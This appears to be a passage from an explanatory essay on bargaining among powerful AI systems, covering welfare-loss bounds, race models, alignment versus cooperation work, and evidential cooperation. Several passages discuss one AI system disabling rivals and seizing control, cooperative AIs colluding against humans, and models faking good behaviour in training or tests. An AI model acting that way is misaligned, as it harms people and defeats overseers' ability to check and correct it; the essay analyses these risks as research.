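| Individual capability (IC) | What an agent gets with the best and worst it could get, given what the others do | The agent responds as well as possible |
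| Collective alignment (CA) | Each agent's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest average utility | All agents have the same preferences |
| Collective capability (CC) | The average utility the agents reach with their worst equilibrium and the best possible average | The agents cooperate as well as their individual capabilities allow |

For example, an agent that could have got anything from 2 to 10 and gets 8 has an individual capability of 0.75. If perfectly rational agents would average 3 in their worst equilibrium and could average 4 at best, a group that averages 3.5 has a collective capability of 0.5. Like b, collective capability is a position on a scale, but its scale starts at the worst equilibrium, which may be much better than the worst possible outcome.

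The main theorem limits how far the principals' average utility can fall below the best they could have had:

loss ≤ (4K/n) · Σ m_i(1 − IA_i) + r · [(w_0 − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w_max − w_0)] + R

The sum covers losses from agents that don't share their principals' preferences. Here *n* is the number of principals, m_i is the strength of principal *i*'s preferences, and *K* depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of preferences. The square brackets contain the agents' own losses, where w_max is the best average utility they could reach, w_0 is their average in the worst equilibrium if they are perfectly rational, and w_ε is the same average given their actual capabilities. The number *r* converts the agents' utilities into the principals', and *R* corrects for conversion rates that differ between agents. If the rates are equal or all the agents have the same preferences, *r* can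 be chosen to make *R* zero.

If the agents are rational and share their principals' preferences on the same scale, the formula simplifies, and the loss is at most (1 − CC)(w_max − w_0). This bound is 0.5 in the example with averages of 3 and 4.

A second bound covers losses that no amount of skill can remove. It compares w_max with the ideal average, w_ideal, which everyone could reach only by getting their favourite outcome at the same time. If m_i now measures the strength of agent *i*'s preferences, then:

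w_ideal − w_max ≤ (K/n) · Σ m_i · (1 − CA)

For the cars, the ideal average is 6 and the best available is 4, because each wants the motorway to itself.

Agents that serve their principals perfectly can still produce a bad result. Suppose two agents get 99 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 100. Two perfectly rational and loyal agents will both refuse to cooperate, so each principal gets 1 instead of 99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible welfare, even if the agents' preferences are almost identical.

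Small mistakes can also do far more harm when several agents interact. An agent acting alone that falls 1 per cent short of its best response loses 1 per cent of what was at stake. In some games with several agents, perfect rationality gives everyone their ideal outcome, but arbitrarily small shortfalls can leave everyone with almost the worst outcome. In many other games, small shortfalls do less harm, and the bound is tighter.

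In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes, the principals' average utility rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, perhaps because agents can coordinate easily in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds became looser.

Capability was also much harder than alignment to estimate from observed behaviour. If agents always cooperate badly, an observer may never see what they could have achieved. Watching them only together doesn't show how well each would do alone. Records of past negotiations have similar gaps, which make it hard to estimate b from them.

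Sourbut and colleagues describe solving all four problems as, in general, necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. But their results show that perfectly capable and loyal agents are certain to reach a Pareto-efficient outcome for their principals, though it may not be the one with the highest average utility. For that, the agents' utilities must also give each principal the right weight, which raises again the problem of adding up different parties' utilities.

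### How many powerful AI systems should we expect?

If one AI system takes control of everything, it has no one on Earth left to bargain with, and the outcome depends on its values. If several survive, their number helps determine which of the calculations above applies.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first powerful system tries to disable the second before it can defend itself. The attack succeeds if:

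attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how far the second system is behind the first. How long each system takes to become powerful makes no difference if it is the same for both. In one example, somebody expects the lag to last months while attacks and defences take days, and estimates a probability of at least 92 per cent that there will be a single winner. In another, attacks take twice as long as the lag on average, and the probability of a single winner is about 0.3 per cent.

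More rivals make a single winner less likely, for the same reason that they make universal agreement less likely. If a leader had a 92 per cent chance of beating each of nine rivals, and these chances were independent, it would beat all nine only 47 per cent of the time. Here too, correlation would raise the chance of beating them all, and the outcomes may be correlated because a single method of attack might work on every rival. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that the leader would have to divide its resources between targets, and that more potential attackers would give every system more reason to build defences.

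Their model assumes that AI systems don't settle conflicts by bargaining. They argue that the systems would have private information and couldn't trust each other's promises, but accept that bargaining would make several survivors more likely. So how many systems survive depends partly on how often they settle.

Recent leads in AI capabilities have been short. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 topped the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead lasted just over three months. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI also calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that models anyone can download have been about four months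 behind since January 2026.

These figures suggest that several developers could build very powerful systems at nearly the same time. But even a seven-week lag would be long if a decisive cyberattack took only a few days.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a speculative blog post, argues that a short lead is decisive only if an AI system can improve itself much faster than its rivals can catch up. Suppose capability doubles every three months and the leader is one month ahead. The leader is then about 1.3 times as capable as its rival, and that ratio stays the same if both keep improving at the same rate. If capability doubled every three days, a 30-day lead would make the leader about 1,000 times as capable. Such fast growth is unlikely, according to the post, because training a new model takes months and each gain seems to need more resources than the last.

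A leading system might still grow until it could overpower any single rival. The post argues that the others would anticipate this and form a coalition, as players of strategy games do when one of them gets too strong. It therefore concludes that the likely result is a few powerful systems of different strengths, though it calls confident predictions foolhardy. It adds that one system could also pull ahead by stopping its rivals from settling space.

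A coalition could also outgrow everyone outside it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that after AI automates most work, larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones. A country or trading bloc with just over half of the world's output could then leave everyone else behind without fighting. The strongest objection it finds is that others would copy the leader's technology, and stopping them would take a large, well-coordinated effort.

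Such a bloc might also break up. If 51 of 100 equal parties outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25 in the same way. Parties that foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could hold a bloc together, and that AI might help its members make binding commitments not to split.

Having more systems also means more variety in their values. The AI Futures Project thinks a close race between companies would make it more likely that some powerful AI system has good values, and also that another has bad ones. If each of ten systems had an independent 10 per cent chance of sharing the modeller's values, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one did, and it would be almost certain that at least one didn't.

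Copies with the same goals may act as one party, so there may be fewer bargaining parties than running programs. In the fictional scenario, the merged party consists of hundreds of thousands of copies of two systems.

Someone unsure how many parties to expect should calculate U for each possible number and then average the results, weighted by probability. Suppose two parties and ten are equally likely, each pair settles 95 per cent of the time, and one failure ruins the whole outcome. Expected utility is then about 29. Calculating U only for the average number of parties, six, would give 19.

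## Does sharing values or being cooperative matter more?

No developer can decide how many powerful AI systems there will be, but each can influence what its own system is like. Soto uses the two-outcome model to ask whether it is better to make a system share the modeller's values or to make it cooperative, meaning inclined to reach settlements.

The answer depends on how much total expected utility, U, rises when the system becomes slightly more likely to share the modeller's values, compared with when it becomes slightly more likely to be cooperative. To calculate these increases, we need to describe both the system and the population it belongs to.

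### One system among many

Four numbers describe the population. All of them count agents by the resources they control, so an agent with twice the resources counts twice.

- F_V is the share of agents that have the modeller's values.
- F_C|V is the share of those agents that are cooperative.
- F_C|¬V is the share of agents with other values that are cooperative.
- F_I is the share of all resources held by the one system that the modeller can influence.

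Three more numbers describe that system:

- p_V is the probability that it has the modeller's values.
- p_C|V is the probability that it is cooperative if it has those values.
- p_C|¬V is the probability that it is cooperative if it has other values.

Alignment work raises p_V, the probability that a system has the right values. Cooperation work can raise either p_C|V or p_C|¬V, the probability that a system is cooperative if it has the right values or if it doesn't. Raising each of these two probabilities is a separate project in the model, because methods that work on a system with the right values may fail on one with the wrong values.

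### How a change in one system affects total utility

Work on one system affects U in steps. It changes one of the system's probabilities, which slightly changes the population, which changes the settlement rate b, the best case U_B or the worst case U_¬B. The chain rule from calculus multiplies the rates of change along each route and adds up the routes. If *a* is the amount of effort, then:

dU/da = dU/dF_V · dF_V/da + dU/dF_C|V · dF_C|V/da + dU/dF_C|¬V · dF_C|¬V/da

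The share of agents with the modeller's values can affect all three inputs to U:

dU/dF_V = (U_B − U_¬B) · db/dF_V + b · dU_B/dF_V + (1 − b) · dU_¬B/dF_V

The model assumes that cooperativeness affects only the settlement rate, so the other two rates are simpler:

dU/dF_C|V = (U_B − U_¬B) · db/dF_C|V

dU/dF_C|¬V = (U_B − U_¬B) · db/dF_C|¬V

The effect on the population depends on the system's share of all resources, F_I. F_V rises by F_I times the increase in p_V, the probability that the system has the modeller's values. For example, if the system holds 5 per cent of all resources and becomes 10 percentage points more likely to have those values, F_V rises by half a percentage point.

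Raising p_C|V by one unit raises F_C|V by F_I · p_V/F_V. We multiply by p_V because raising p_C|V makes no difference if the system turns out to have other values. We divide by F_V because one system makes up a larger share of a smaller group. By the same reasoning, raising p_C|¬V by one unit raises F_C|¬V by F_I · (1 − p_V)/(1 − F_V).

Alignment work also has a side effect. If the system would be unusually cooperative for an agent with the modeller's values, bringing it into that group raises the group's average. The group it leaves changes too. Putting all this together gives the value of a unit rise in each probability:

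- **Alignment (p_V):** F_I · [(U_B − U_¬B) · D + b · dU_B/dF_V + (1 − b) · dU_¬B/dF_V]
- **Cooperativeness with shared values (p_C|V):** (U_B − U_¬B) · db/dF_C|V · p_V · F_I/F_V
- **Cooperativeness with other values (p_C|¬V):** (U_B − U_¬B) · db/dF_C|¬V · (1 − p_V) · F_I/(1 − F_V)

D is the full effect on the settlement rate of moving resources to agents with the modeller's values, including the side effect:

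D = db/dF_V + db/dF_C|V · (p_C|V − F_C|V)/F_V − db/dF_C|¬V · (p_C|¬V − F_C|¬V)/(1 − F_V)

Alignment work is valuable because it improves the best and worst cases and may also change how often bargaining succeeds. Cooperation work is valuable only because it moves the future from the worst case towards the best, so its value is proportional to the gap between them.

### A worked comparison

Suppose again that the best case is worth 100 and the worst case −50. 10 per cent of agents share the modeller's values (F_V = 0.1), and the system holds 5 per cent of all resources (F_I = 0.05). The system has a 30 per cent chance of sharing the modeller's values (p_V = 0.3). The cooperative shares and probabilities are all 0.6.

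We also need to know how the population affects the outcome. The simplest assumption about b is that it equals the overall share of cooperative agents:

b = F_V · F_C|V + (1 − F_V) · F_C|¬V = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.6

Finally, suppose, again with invented numbers, that U_B rises by 100 and U_¬B by 50 for each unit of F_V. If the modeller's values spread from 10 to 20 per cent of agents, the best case improves from 100 to 110 and the worst from −50 to −45.

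Since agents with and without the modeller's values are equally cooperative, D is zero, and the three values are:

- Alignment: 0.05 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50) = 4.0
- Cooperativeness with shared values: 150 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05/0.1 = 2.25
- Cooperativeness with other values: 150 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.05/0.9 = 5.25

A unit rise would take a probability from 0 to 1, which is far more than any project could achieve. A rise of ten percentage points changes U by a tenth as much. We can check this for alignment by recomputing U. If p_V rises from 0.3 to 0.4, F_V rises to 0.105, the best case to 100.5 and the worst case to −49.75. U therefore rises from 40 to 0.6 × 100.5 − 0.4 × 49.75 = 40.4.

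The size of the group cancels out of both cooperation values. Agents with the modeller's values hold only a tenth of all resources, so making them more cooperative does little for the overall settlement rate. But the system would make up a large part of such a small group, so it changes the group's average a lot. What remains is:

- Cooperativeness with shared values: (U_B − U_¬B) · F_I · p_V
- Cooperativeness with other values: (U_B − U_¬B) · F_I · (1 − p_V)

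The ratio of the two is therefore p_V to 1 − p_V, here 3 to 7. Soto therefore advises people to "make cooperative the kind of system most likely to happen". That means making misaligned systems cooperative if they expect alignment to fail, and aligned systems cooperative if they expect it to succeed.

### What could change the order

F_I multiplies all three values, so the size of the system doesn't affect which is largest. Other inputs do:

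| Change to the example | Alignment | Cooperativeness with shared values | Cooperativeness with other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.25 | **5.25** |
| The system is 70% likely to share the values | 4.0 | **5.25** | 2.25 |
| The worst case is −1,000 | 4.0 | 16.5 | **38.5** |
| The system is 80% likely to be cooperative with shared values and 40% without | **7.0** | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| A settlement needs both sides to be cooperative | 3.4 | **14.85** | 3.15 |

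A worse worst case makes cooperation matter more because it widens the gap that cooperation helps to close. The value of alignment stays at 4.0 only because we still assume that U_¬B rises by 50 per unit of F_V. If failure is so bad because agents with other values make threats, replacing those agents might raise U_¬B much faster than that.

The 80 and 40 per cent row concerns the side effect of alignment. When b equals the overall cooperative share, D simplifies to p_C|V − p_C|¬V, which is how much more likely the system is to be cooperative with the modeller's values than without them. In the original example, alignment becomes the most valuable of the three if this difference exceeds about 17 percentage points. A difference that large seems possible. Few people want their AI system to be spiteful, so a system that shared their values would probably lack one cause of conflict.

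The last row changes how b works. The settlement rate is supposed to describe bargaining by agents with the modeller's values. Suppose each of them meets other agents at random and settles only if both sides are cooperative. Then b is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and cooperativeness with shared values is worth almost five times as much as cooperativeness with other values. Every bargain that counts now includes an agent with the modeller's values, and a system with 5 per cent of all resources could be a large part of a group with 10 per cent. Soto's advice therefore depends on the assumption that making a group more cooperative helps in proportion to the group's size. (It also assumes that agents don't deal mostly with others like themselves.)

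Making other agents cooperative could do harm. Clifton and colleagues warn that AI systems that are better at cooperating may be better at colluding against humans. If two misaligned systems settle their differences and then act together against everyone else, there are more settlements, but bargaining hasn't gone better for agents with the modeller's values. If more cooperation among other agents raised b only a third as much as the example assumes, cooperativeness with other values would be worth 1.75 instead of 5.25, making it the least valuable of the three.

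### What a year of work would achieve

The three values are for equal changes in probability, but a year of research may change one probability much more than another. To compare projects, we have to multiply each value by its tractability, which is how much a given effort raises the probability.

Suppose one team could spend a year raising p_V by 1 percentage point, p_C|V by 2 points, or p_C|¬V by half a point. U would rise by 0.04, 0.045, or about 0.026, respectively. In this case, making aligned systems more cooperative is slightly better than working on alignment, although it had the lowest value per percentage point. With the original numbers, work on p_C|¬V is better than work on alignment only if the same effort raises p_C|¬V at least 0.76 times as much as it would raise p_V. For p_C|V, the threshold is 1.78 times.

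Soto assumes that each hour of work raises a probability by the same amount. This can be reasonable even if progress comes in jumps. If nobody knows whether a breakthrough needs 1,000 hours or 100,000, each extra hour adds roughly the same small chance of reaching it. The assumption is less reasonable for engineering projects with a known minimum size. If a method for making systems cooperative takes at least 10,000 hours to build into a real system, the first 1,000 hours achieve nothing unless somebody supplies the rest.

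One objection to work on aligned systems is that they could do most of the research themselves, and faster, and could ask their overseers before taking a drastic step. Clifton and colleagues write that this could fail if developers lock in a design that can't solve problems of trust, if AI systems unintentionally corrupt their overseers' preferences, or if a catastrophe leaves nobody able to correct a misunderstanding. So they give priority to preventing aligned systems from making catastrophic bargaining decisions early on, because developers can't leave that problem until later.

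Work on misaligned systems faces a different objection. If developers can't give a system the values they want, there is little reason to think they could make it cooperative. Clifton and colleagues answer that broad changes to training might be enough. A system may acquire a goal its developers didn't intend before it understands training well enough to fake good behavior. Developers could therefore remove rewards for beating rivals from early training, since these rewards can make a system spiteful, without knowing which unintended goal it will have. They would have much less chance of teaching a misaligned system a subtle approach to bargaining.

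### Traits that make an AI system cooperative

Several traits could make a system more likely to settle, and developers might be able to influence them even if alignment fails:

- **No spite.** The system doesn't value frustrating what others want. A mild desire to retaliate against bad behaviour may be acceptable if it discourages such behaviour without making conflicts worse.
- **Diminishing returns to resources.** The system accepts smaller shares and avoids risky fights.
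- **Some concern for what humans want.** Giving humans a good life in one solar system would cost a system that controls much of the universe almost nothing, so even weak concern might be enough.
- **A decision theory that favours cooperation.** The system treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose.

Some of these fit the model badly. Diminishing returns, for example, raise b, but they also improve the best settlement the other side can get. In the earlier example of unequal conflict, the weaker side's largest possible share rose from 40 to 64 per cent when the stronger side had square-root rather than linear utility. The model leaves out this rise in U_B because cooperativeness affects only b in it.

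Researchers can study how these traits arise in current language models. They could compare models trained only on games where one player's gain is another's loss with models also trained on games where both can gain. They could also give a model dilemmas with actual payoffs and vary one detail at a time to see whether its choices depend on the stakes or on the wording.

Training a model directly on examples of good behaviour may not make it less spiteful in situations where humans no longer control it, because developers can't reproduce those situations in training. The change may also be shallow and hold only in the cases they can test. If a lack of spite appears fairly often without special effort, developers could instead train several models in different ways and use the one that does best in tests. This would still be a desperate measure, because a capable model might recognise the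 test and fake the result.

### Our choices as evidence about distant civilisations

Suppose two AI systems with identical code must each choose whether to cooperate, without being able to communicate. Each gains by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because it evaluates a choice only by its effects. Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice is evidence of. It recommends cooperating, because identical code will produce the same choice, so one system's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other cooperates too.

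Agents may not have to be exact copies to cooperate on the basis of similarity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes mathematical agents that treat their own deliberation as evidence about others who deliberate similarly. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave language-model agents a single score for how similar another player was, without the records behind it, and found that such signals can induce cooperation.

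Evidential cooperation in large worlds extends the idea to the whole universe. According to the explainer *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Caspar Oesterheld introduced it in 2017. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains civilisations whose decisions resemble ours but whose values differ. We can't affect them, but giving some weight to their values may be evidence that they give some weight to ours.

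This could change how we choose between spreading our values and encouraging cooperation. Treutlein reports Oesterheld's argument that promoting our own values could become pointless, because if we do it, that is evidence that other civilisations are promoting theirs, and the efforts might cancel out.

### How many civilisations share our values?

Soto added evidential cooperation to the model in a follow-up post. The original model describes AI systems but not the civilisations that build them, so the extension also needs c_V, the share of civilisations with the modeller's values. Soto derives c_V from F_V and p_V.

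Suppose every civilisation has the same chance, p_V, of giving its AI system its own values. A civilisation with the modeller's values then produces a system with those values with probability p_V. A civilisation with other values can do so only by accident, when its alignment work fails. Soto assumes that such a failed system has the modeller's values with probability F_V, the same share as in the whole population of AI systems. This gives:

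F_V = c_V · p_V + (1 − c_V) · (1 − p_V) · F_V

With F_V = 0.1 and p_V = 0.3, this becomes:

0.1 = 0.3 · c_V + 0.07 · (1 − c_V)

c_V = 0.03/0.23 ≈ 0.13

About 13 per cent of civilisations share the modeller's values, compared with 10 per cent of AI systems. The figures differ because the equation allows a failed system to have the modeller's values by luck only if its makers had other values. If luck worked the same way whatever the makers' values, c_V would be exactly 0.1.

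Soto also points out that training might almost never produce our values by accident, in which case the probability could be far below F_V, or even zero. At zero, c_V would be 0.1/0.3, or about 33 per cent. The equation has no sensible solution if p_V is below F_V. For example, with F_V = 0.1 and p_V = 0.05, c_V would be negative.

### Correcting the value of cooperation work

The correction also needs two guesses about correlation. α_V is how much our choosing some kind of work raises the probability that a random civilisation with our values chooses it too, and α_¬V is the same increase for a random civilisation with other values.

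Consider work on making misaligned systems cooperative. Our doing this work directly raises F_C|¬V through our own system. For evidential reasons, we should add:

dp_C|¬V/da · (1 − p_V) · [c_V · α_V + (1 − c_V) · α_¬V · (1 − F_V)]

The factor 1 − p_V appears because another civilisation's work on misaligned systems matters only if its alignment work fails. Civilisations with other values also get a factor of 1 − F_V, because a misaligned system might happen to have our values, and we are counting only those that don't.

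Suppose α_V is 0.1 and α_¬V is 0.01. Per unit of p_C|¬V, the direct effect on F_C|¬V is about 0.039 and the evidential effect is:

0.7 × (0.13 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.015

Each unit of F_C|¬V is worth 150 × 0.9 = 135, so the correction adds about 2.0 to the original 5.25. (Strictly, we should divide the extra term by the 90 per cent of agents without our values, as we did for the direct effect. It would then add about 2.2.)

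The correction doesn't contain F_I, because it concerns what happens in other civilisations. A system that holds 5 per cent of its region's resources may hold a tiny fraction of the universe's. If F_I were 0.0005 instead of 0.05, the direct value would fall from 5.25 to about 0.05, while the evidential part would stay at 2.0. Nearly the whole result would then depend on the guesses about correlation. Soto found that small positive correlations dominated the calculation less than expected, but could still determine which work was best in many cases.

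### When doing one thing is evidence against another

If we choose cooperation work, that is evidence that other civilisations also do more of it, and therefore less of something else. An estimate that 10 per cent of AI systems share our values already includes some guess about how much alignment work those civilisations do.

Soto handles this with a rough rule. One unit of evidence that others do one of the three kinds of work counts as −0.5 units for each of the other two, so that the changes add up to zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that one more unit of each kind of work elsewhere would be worth the same as in our example:

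| Kind of work | Value of one unit | Value after subtracting half of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 4.0 | 4.0 − 0.5 × (2.25 + 5.25) = 0.25 |
| Cooperativeness with shared values | 2.25 | 2.25 − 0.5 × (4.0 + 5.25) ≈ −2.4 |
| Cooperativeness with other values | 5.25 | 5.25 − 0.5 × (4.0 + 2.25) ≈ 2.1 |

The order stays the same, but work on aligned systems now looks like bad news, because it suggests that other civilisations are neglecting more valuable work. The three results always add up to zero, so evidence that other civilisations are doing more work overall is never counted. Soto suggests that one could add "do nothing" as a fourth option. Evidence for one kind of work would then partly be evidence against doing nothing, and the penalties would be smaller.

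### Are the correlations real?

Soto considers these corrections more speculative than the rest of the model. Our choice between alignment and cooperation work may depend on accidents of our history or quirks of our values, in which case it would be little evidence of what anyone else chooses. Soto also mentions a reply for people who are unsure whether the correlations exist, the "evidentialist's wager". Acting as if they exist does little harm if they don't, and the stakes are enormous if they do, because so many civilisations are involved. In the model, someone who thinks α_V has a 10 per cent chance of being 0.1 and is otherwise zero could use 0.01.

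DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, considers it plausible, at least on one model of decision-making, that even if correlations exist, they are mostly with civilisations that already agree with us. An agent similar enough to us to make the same choice may also have similar values, which would leave nothing to trade.

Buhler made a similar argument in 2023 in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a post about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) that was published later and may not reflect Buhler's current views. For two agents' decisions to be linked, the agents must accept the same decision theory, process information in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. People can react differently to the same argument depending on their mood or who presents it, so even one person's decisions on different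 days might not be linked. Buhler accepted evidential cooperation in theory, but thought we can't predict which different values the linked agents have, so we would probably give something up for the wrong values.

These objections reduce Soto's correction but don't necessarily eliminate it. If we set α_¬V to zero, so that we are correlated only with civilisations that share our values, the correction in the example falls from 2.0 to 1.2. Those civilisations also risk building misaligned systems, so it is still good news if they work on making such systems cooperative. The correction disappears only if α_V is also zero, which Buhler's point about moods makes more likely.

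There may also be no way to learn the right values of α. Suppose Alice decides against making a commitment because she predicts that Bob would react badly, when in fact he would have cooperated. Alice never finds out, because nobody observes how Bob would have responded. Two highly capable agents could agree on all the facts they can check and still disagree about such cases indefinitely. The problem is worse for distant civilisations, whose choices we can't observe at all.

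### Bargaining with agents we will never meet

Soto's correction measures how common each kind of work is, but doesn't determine how much to give up for other values. Treutlein treats this as a bargaining problem with incomplete information, in which the parties don't know each other's values or circumstances. Without negotiating, each agent works out which compromise similar agents would choose and then carries out its own part.

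In this model, a large number of agents live in separate universes. Each agent has a type, which consists of its values and its situation. It knows its own type and has beliefs about everybody else's. Treutlein assumes that an agent's utility is the sum of what each universe contributes to it, so the expected utility of an agent of type *t* is:

EU_t = u_t,t + (n − 1) · Σ p(t′|t) · u_t′,t

Here *n* is the number of agents, p(t′|t) is the probability an agent of type *t* assigns to another agent having type *t′*, and u_t′,t is how much an agent of type *t′* does for type *t*. With many agents, the first term hardly matters. An agent then gains from a compromise if it expects to receive more from other types than it expects to lose because agents of its own type also compromise.

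Suppose an agent thinks that three quarters of the others share its values. If the compromise costs it 1 unit for each of those agents, it has to receive at least 3 units from each of the rest to break even. An agent that thinks everyone shares its values can't gain from trade.

Treutlein calculates how fast the gains shrink in a case with two equally common types, each of which thinks its own type is more common elsewhere. The compromise is the Nash solution. The following figures come from his formulas, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case:

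| Belief that another agent has the other type | Resources spent on the other type (square-root utility) | Gain from trade (square-root utility) | Resources spent on the other type (logarithmic utility) | Gain from trade (logarithmic utility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

With square-root utility, the gains from cooperation fall much faster than an agent's estimate of how common the other type is. An agent that thinks the other type is rare expects less help from it, and each side also devotes fewer resources to the other. Stuart Armstrong noticed this effect and called it a "double decrease". With logarithmic utility, the gains fall more slowly, because returns diminish so quickly that even a small share of the resources is worth a lot.

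If DiGiovanni is right that agents are mostly correlated with those who share their values, the lower rows of the table are the relevant ones. Treutlein shows that doubting whether another type reasons like us has the same effect as believing that the type is rare.

### Which compromise would similar agents choose?

In ordinary game theory, a compromise between agents that can't affect each other would collapse, because each would do better by pursuing only its own values. Treutlein therefore uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium. This is a set of beliefs about what everyone will do, in which each agent's choice has the highest expected utility given what that choice indicates about the others' choices. If the agents' choices are independent, it is an ordinary equilibrium.

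Treutlein proves that any compromise can be a dependency equilibrium if every type does at least as well under it as it would by pursuing only its own values. The Nash solution meets this condition, but so do many other compromises. Evidential reasoning can therefore support cooperation without determining which compromise the agents adopt, so they still have to choose the same weights for each other's values.

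The Nash solution depends on the disagreement point, which isn't clearly defined when nobody negotiates. It could be the outcome when everyone pursues only their own values. Or each agent could choose its fallback to improve its bargaining position, as Nash proposed in 1953. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each in the ordinary equilibrium. If they use threats as fallbacks, the disagreement point is −3 and 2, and the Nash solution adds 5.5 and 2.75, for totals of 2.5 and 4.75. The first player then does worse than without any compromise. Treutlein thinks threats should matter less between agents that can't interact, but leaves the question open.

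A compromise among all the agents may also be unstable because some would do better in a smaller group. In another example, three agents get 3 each without cooperation. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67. But the third can do little for the others, and the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other.

Treutlein proves that, under his assumption about utilities, there is always a compromise that no group would want to leave if it expects outsiders to respond with whichever of their own efficient compromises is worst for the group. If a group instead expects each outsider to pursue only its own values, there may be no such compromise. Suppose three agents get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursues only its own values. The third gets 15 because the other two happen to produce things it likes. If those two cooperate with each other, they get 8 each and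 the third gets only 5. If the third agent expects the others to pursue only their own values, it will refuse anything less than 15, but no compromise can give it that much and still keep the other two from leaving.

All these results assume that the agents start from the same beliefs about how common each type is and revise them using what they know about themselves. Treutlein considers this assumption unrealistic for humans. Without it, gains from trade could shrink further or the analysis could fail.

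## What have published estimates concluded?

Hardly anyone has published a numerical estimate of the value of better bargaining. *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (Tomasik, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) gives the most explicit one, that one person working for a year on international cooperation would prevent 6 × 10⁻²¹ of all future suffering. The figure is so small partly because it is one person's share of a huge campaign, and partly because it covers only one unlikely scenario.

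### Ten factors multiplied together

The estimate is a product of ten guesses, most of them conditional on the ones before. Tomasik set them low on purpose:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Nothing other than AI wipes out humanity in the next few centuries | 40% |
| Humanity develops strong AI in that time | 20% |
| The AI takes on human values | 5% |
| Those values then last indefinitely | 5% |
| By default, nations race to build AI that serves their own interests | 10% |
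| A big enough campaign turns the race into a compromise | 10% |
| One year of one person's work, as a share of that campaign | 1 in 10 billion |
| The compromise reduces suffering | by 1 in 1,000 |
| The difference between the nations' values would otherwise have been permanent | 10% |
| Discount because the work might backfire | 0.3 |

The campaign would employ one in every 100 working adults, about 50 million people, for 200 years. For comparison, Tomasik notes that the US government employs just over 4 million. He assumes that half the effort would have half the chance of success.

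If each of the ten guesses were half its true value, multiplying them would give about a thousandth of the correct result. The 20 per cent chance of strong AI within a few centuries looks much too low, and replacing it with 100 per cent would make the result five times larger. However, if strong AI comes soon, there won't be 200 years for the campaign.

The discount for backfiring is the only factor that could make the result negative. The work could backfire if, for example, activists changed nuclear policy in a way that upset deterrence and made conflicts worse. Tomasik supposes that the work has a 65 per cent chance of promoting cooperation and a 35 per cent chance of hindering it by the same amount, which gives a factor of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. If the chance of helping were 50 per cent, the product would be zero, and below that the work would do harm on average. The estimate is therefore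 a lower bound only for people who are confident that the work helps more often than it hurts.

### How much the compromise contributes

Only Tomasik's figure of 1 in 1,000 measures how much better a compromise is than a race. He imagines two superpowers with equal chances of winning, one of which cares slightly more about suffering. The future contains an amount of suffering *X* if that one wins and 1.02*X* if its rival does. The expected suffering without a deal is therefore 1.01*X*, and Tomasik supposes that a compromise would lower it to 1.009*X*.

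This is far less than the gain in his example of the ecologists and the animal welfarists, where a deal was worth 60 to each side and a fight 50. The gain is smaller mainly because the two superpowers want nearly the same thing. Even if the more caring side got its way completely, suffering would fall by only 0.01*X*, and the compromise achieves a tenth of that. If the rival's victory instead meant suffering of 2*X*, a compromise that again achieved a tenth of the possible reduction would lower suffering from 1.5*X* to 1.45*X*, or by 1 in 30. The final result would be more than 30 times larger.

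The factor also leaves out the damage from wars and carried-out threats, because Tomasik compares the compromise with a race that somebody simply wins. The gap between U_B and U_¬B in the two-outcome model includes that damage, so it could be much wider.

### From a fraction to years of suffering

To turn the fraction into an amount, Tomasik estimates how many years of suffering people today could influence:

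10⁴⁸ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10²⁵

The first number comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calculated that 10³⁸ people could live in our supercluster of galaxies for about 10¹⁰ years. Tomasik assumes that one part in 100,000 of their experience would be suffering, and that the probability of a future this large is 10⁻⁸. The 10⁻¹⁰ is a discount for how unlikely it would be that we are the ones able to affect so many lives.

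Multiplying 10²⁵ by 6 × 10⁻²¹ gives 60,000 years of suffering prevented per year of work, or about 150 days per dollar if the work costs $150,000 a year. Tomasik then changes the last discount from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵, which makes the estimate 100,000 times larger, at 6 billion years per year of work, or 40,000 years per dollar. The assumptions about bargaining are the same in both estimates, and hardly any evidence favours one discount over the other.

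The discount applies equally to two projects that both aim to affect the distant future, so it cancels out when we compare them, but it does matter when we compare cooperation work with something that helps people or animals now.

Tomasik warns against using the estimate to rank projects. It covers only one narrow scenario, and he thinks most of the benefit of cooperation probably lies in others. For example, cooperation might slow an arms race and leave more time to think before anyone makes irreversible decisions. Other kinds of work also have side effects that a single chain of probabilities would miss. He doubts that cooperation would come first in such a calculation. His main argument for cooperation is that nearly every value system gains when there is more to share, which seems to him more reliably good than almost anything else.

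### Soto's unpublished sensitivity analyses

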